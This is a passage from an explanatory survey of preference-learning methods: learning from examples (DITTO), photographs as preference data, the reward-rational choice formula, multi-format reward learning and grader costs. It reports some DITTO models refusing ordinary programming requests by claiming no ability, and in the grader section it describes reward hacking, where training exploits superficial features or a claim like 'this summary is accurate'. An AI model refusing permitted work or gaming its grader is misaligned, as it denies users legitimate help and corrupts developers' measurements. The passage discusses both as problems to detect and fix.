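3. Software pairs the outputs. In 90% of the pairs, the person's example counts as better than an output from the current round or an earlier one. In the other 10%, an output from a later round counts as better than one from an earlier round.
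4. Direct preference optimization trains the model on these pairs, and the process repeats from step 2.

DITTO doesn't require people to label pairs. With GPT-4 as the judge, it won 70.1% of its comparisons, compared with 57.3% when the model wrote all its outputs at the start of training.

The researchers also recruited 16 people on Twitter, many of them PhD students who were used to writing prompts. Each provided four emails for two tasks, with GPT-4 drafts that they could edit or ignore. They then compared emails for two new tasks without knowing which method had produced them.

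| Method | Comparisons won |
|---|---|
| DITTO, trained on the four emails | 68.8% |
| Imitation of the four emails | 55.5% |
| GPT-4 with the four emails in its prompt | 51.6% |
| GPT-4 with a prompt the person wrote | 46.9% |
| GPT-4 with the task alone | 27.3% |

DITTO was significantly better than every other method, although it started from a much weaker model than GPT-4. People's own prompts did slightly worse than their example emails, by about six of the 128 comparisons in which each method appeared. That difference is too small to show that people convey their preferences better by example than by description.

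#### Four examples against 500 choices

Shaikh and colleagues also compared examples with pairwise choices. One of the researchers wrote four examples and labelled 500 pairs of outputs. Training on pairs from the original model never brought its performance close to DITTO's. Even when the pairs came from a model that had already been trained to imitate the four examples, training on all 500 did not match DITTO.

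The paper concludes that examples are at least ten times as efficient, but this is based on one person's labels and 20 test comparisons at each stage. The explanation is plausible, though. The original model's emails were all unlike the researcher's own, so choosing between them couldn't show what the researcher wanted. More varied candidates, such as those Zhang and colleagues generated, might have narrowed the gap.

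An example also contains things its author doesn't care about. If the woman writes a sixty-word summary that begins with the vote, the model may copy her typing errors as readily as her word count. Accidental features are less consistent across several examples on different subjects. In another of the researchers' tests, most of the improvement came from the first three examples. Shaikh and colleagues describe a method by Gao and colleagues that instead turns a person's edits into written rules, so the person can check what the system has learned.

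Training on so few examples caused some DITTO models to refuse to write computer programs and reply that they had no idea how. Switching off the added parameters for unrelated requests solved this.

### Real images instead of preference labels

Someone else's work can play the same role as a person's own example. Image models usually learn from choices between two generated images, and both may have unnatural colours or distorted details. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *When Preference Labels Fall Short*, used professional photographs as the better images:

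1. They took photographs from an existing collection and kept the more colourful ones.
2. Software found the most eye-catching part of each photograph, and an older image model redrew that part, usually less well.
3. They discarded pairs with no clear difference and kept the 512 whose photographs scored highest on PickScore, a model that predicts human preferences.
4. They trained the image model to favour photographs over its own outputs, then to favour each original over its damaged copy.

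The table shows results for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. HPSv3, like PickScore, predicts human preferences, while DeQA measures image quality.

| Training data | PickScore | HPSv3 | DeQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 22.42 | 10.03 | 4.09 |
| 851,000 pairs labelled by people | 22.70 | 10.79 | 3.96 |
| 512 pairs made from photographs | 22.80 | 12.77 | 4.26 |

Eighteen people also compared images for 60 prompts and preferred the images from the model trained on photographs. The largest gain is on HPSv3, which comes from the same project as the photographs, so that gain may partly reflect a bias toward that kind of picture.

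The training method differed as well as the data, so the result does not show that a photograph is worth more than a thousand labels. On an older model, Chen and colleagues applied their method to generated images from the dataset that supplied the 851,000 pairs. PickScore reached 21.26, compared with 21.03 for ordinary training on all those pairs and 21.04 for the photographs. On all six automatic measures, training on popular AI-generated images from the website Civitai gave better results than training on photographs. Careful selection and the two-stage training therefore seem to matter more than whether the images are real.

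The process still relied on human preferences, because PickScore, which selected the photographs, had learned from people's choices. The photographs also reflect what photographers and their audiences like, which may not help someone who wants a flat cartoon icon. They could be most useful alongside preference data, since models already trained on preferences improved further when the researchers added the photographs.

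### Treating every answer as a choice

A comparison and a drawing look like different kinds of data, but one formula can cover both. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat every answer as a choice from all the answers the person could have given:

P(answer) = exp(β × its score) / sum of exp(β × score) over all possible answers

Here β measures how reliably the person picks the best answer. At 0 she picks at random, and at very high values she almost always picks the best. With two possible answers and β set to 1, the formula is the Bradley–Terry model. Scores apply to outputs, so the developer first has to translate a sentence or sketch into the output or outputs it stands for, a step called *grounding*.

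Suppose the developer is considering two explanations of what the woman wants. Either she wants the box for the vote to fill 30% of the page and takes off a point for every ten percentage points above or below that, or she wants the box as small as possible and takes off a point for every ten percentage points of its size. With β at 1, the formula gives:

| What she did | Possible answers | Probability if she wants 30% | Probability if she wants it as small as possible |
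|---|---|---|---|
| Chose a 60% box over a 90% one | 60%, 90% | 95% | 95% |
| Drew a 30% box | 10%, 30%, 60%, 90% | 84% | 12% |

Her choice fits both explanations equally well, but her drawing is about seven times as likely under the first as under the second. Both rows use the same scores and formula and differ only in the set of possible answers. A real drawing allows far more sizes, but the calculation works the same way.

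#### Where the assumption fails

The developer sees what the woman drew but has to guess what else she could have drawn. If the drawing tool makes every box at least 30% of the page so that its label fits, the possible answers are 30%, 60% and 90%. Both explanations then give her drawing a probability of 95%, so the developer can't tell from it which is right. A developer who thought she could have drawn a 10% box would wrongly favour the first explanation. Jeon and colleagues warn that this kind of mistake can happen whenever the developer can't see the set of possible answers.

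Grounding can also fail. A robot told not to go into the water can obey by never moving, but someone who wanted it to stand still would have said so, so the system has to consider what other instructions the person might have given. People also often reward or punish a robot relative to how well they expected it to do, so a thumbs-down may mean "worse than I expected" rather than "bad".

People may also be more reliable in one format than another. Someone who draws badly but chooses carefully needs a lower β for their drawings than for their choices, or the system will treat their drawing mistakes as preferences.

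The most serious problem is that the formula assumes the same scores produce every answer. If asking a person about length makes her care more about length, as in a preference reversal, no single set of scores will fit all her answers. A model trained on the combined formats will then fit a compromise that may not describe her preferences in any of them. Comparing the formats in a pilot is a good way to check for this beforehand.

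If the scores stay the same and the errors are independent, the developer can combine answers by multiplying their probabilities. Jeon and colleagues used the formula to work out which kind of answer would be most informative at each stage. In the environments they tested, demonstrations were most informative at first, and comparisons were most informative later, for fine-tuning. They also point out that a person's choice of format is evidence about their preferences. For example, someone who switches a robot off when she could have corrected it probably thinks the problem is serious. Researchers still use the framework. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026), for instance, applies it to demonstrations, comparisons, corrections and emergency stops.

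### Training on several kinds of answer at once

Most experiments that combine many kinds of answer simulate the person giving them. For *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) wrote software that had access to the true reward in ten tasks, including walking robots and highway driving. The software produced ratings, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, descriptions, and comparisons between descriptions.

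Descriptions generally gave the best results. But a simulated "description" consisted of a group of similar moments and their average true reward, which is far more exact than anything a person could write. The researchers also added random errors in proportion to a noise level. For ratings from 1 to 10, a level of 0.1 means a typical error of about one point. As noise increased in the two tasks the paper examines most closely, reward models trained on ratings and comparisons lost more accuracy than those trained on descriptions, perhaps because each description already averaged over many moments.

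Metz and colleagues then averaged the predictions of all six reward models. The average did as well as the best single model in one walking task, but no better than a typical one in another.

In *MAVRL*, Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026) trained one reward model on four kinds of simulated answer, using a separate probability formula for each. The fourth kind was a *stop*, where a supervisor interrupts behaviour that has become too bad. In the table, 0 is the performance of random behaviour and 100 is roughly the performance achieved by training on the true reward.

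| Task | Comparisons | Demonstrations | Ratings | Stops | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid with a cliff | 59.2 | 80.4 | 41.1 | 84.1 | 100.0 |
| Grid with sparse rewards | 80.0 | 95.0 | 58.8 | 90.0 | 100.0 |
| Grid with a trap | 78.3 | 46.5 | 60.4 | 46.1 | 95.3 |
| Swinging up a two-part pendulum | 74.4 | 99.7 | 99.2 | 99.5 | 97.9 |
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 92.2 | 97.4 | 100.0 | 96.5 | 100.0 |
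| Landing a spacecraft | 47.5 | 115.7 | 56.6 | 69.3 | 93.5 |

The combination was the most reliable, never scoring below 93. Averaging separately trained reward models did much worse, scoring between 47 and 94 on the four tasks where the researchers tried it. This may help explain the mixed results of the 2025 study.

However, the combined model also had more data, since it received all four sets of answers. In the grids, for example, it got 64 comparisons, 64 ratings, 256 stops and one demonstration. When Baur and colleagues held the total number of answers fixed, combinations still matched or beat the best single kind in the pendulum, pole and spacecraft tasks, but in the grids, using only one informative kind often worked better. The researchers used an optimiser to choose each mixture, which a developer may not be able to do without knowing the true reward.

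They then made the simulated people less reliable than the reward model assumed. When only the comparisons, only the ratings or only the stops contained errors, the combined model kept at least 90% of its performance in two of the grids, while models trained on a single kind of answer kept as little as 10%. When the demonstrations contained errors, the combined model kept only 38% in one of those grids and 50% in the other, about the same as when all four kinds of answer contained errors. Each grid had only one demonstration, so a single misleading example can evidently lower performance a lot.

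Simulated answers like these follow the formulas that the reward model uses to interpret them, but people's answers may not. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), eight people rated the movements of simulated robots. Training on their ratings worked only slightly worse than training on simulated ones. But unlike the simulated rater, the participants often gave different ratings to attempts with similar true rewards.

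There is less evidence from people about combining formats, though some of it is positive. In L2D2, adding a few physical demonstrations to experts' drawings helped, probably because the developers knew that drawings lacked depth information and chose a second format to provide it.

### Cost, volume and mistakes in the grader

Grader models are popular largely because they are cheap. Scoring 16 answers to each of 3,500 prompts once takes 56,000 judgments. At Lambert's prices for preference labels, these would cost at least $56,000 from people and less than $560 from a model. Checking 7 to 20 criteria separately takes many more judgments, but people need to write the criteria only once.

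Descriptions and examples take longer to give than choices, but a developer may need far fewer of them. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that descriptions concern features, while most other feedback concerns particular outputs. The description "Never give an opinion" applies to every future summary, whereas a choice between two summaries concerns only those two. If writing an example email takes five minutes and comparing two emails takes thirty seconds, four examples take twenty minutes and 500 comparisons take over four hours.

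Ordinary use provides the most feedback, at almost no extra cost. *WildReward* (2026) trained reward models on people's conversations with chatbots, without any labelled pairs, and reports results comparable to or better than those of conventional reward models. But when users leave without complaining, it's hard to tell whether they got what they wanted.

Scores that take little effort to produce are also easier to exploit, because training reinforces whatever scores well. Gunjal and colleagues note that reward models trained on preferences tend to pick up superficial features such as length and formatting. A grader with a rubric can make similar mistakes, such as accepting the sentence "this summary is accurate" as evidence of accuracy. Before training, a developer should test the grader on deliberately bad outputs, including a blank page, an answer to a different question and a fluent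 summary with the wrong result. During training, the developer can ask people to compare recent outputs with earlier ones. If the grader's scores keep rising but people no longer prefer the newer outputs, the developer should stop training and correct the grader.

### When comparisons still work better

Comparisons remain the better choice when people can recognise a good result but can't produce or describe one. They are also useful for settling trade-offs. Gunjal and colleagues set the weights in their rubrics by hand and found that fixed weights could be brittle. Asking people to choose between summaries that meet different criteria could help set those weights.

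AI judges may also benefit from comparing. *TrustRoboReward* (2026) tested several reward models for robots on 1,000 cases that people had also judged. Every model's judgments correlated more strongly with people's when it compared two attempts than when it scored one. For the best model, the correlation was 0.55 when comparing and 0.42 when scoring. Comparisons don't depend on a consistent scale, which may account for much of the gap. A developer with a rubric can still use comparisons by giving the grader two outputs and asking which one meets each criterion better.
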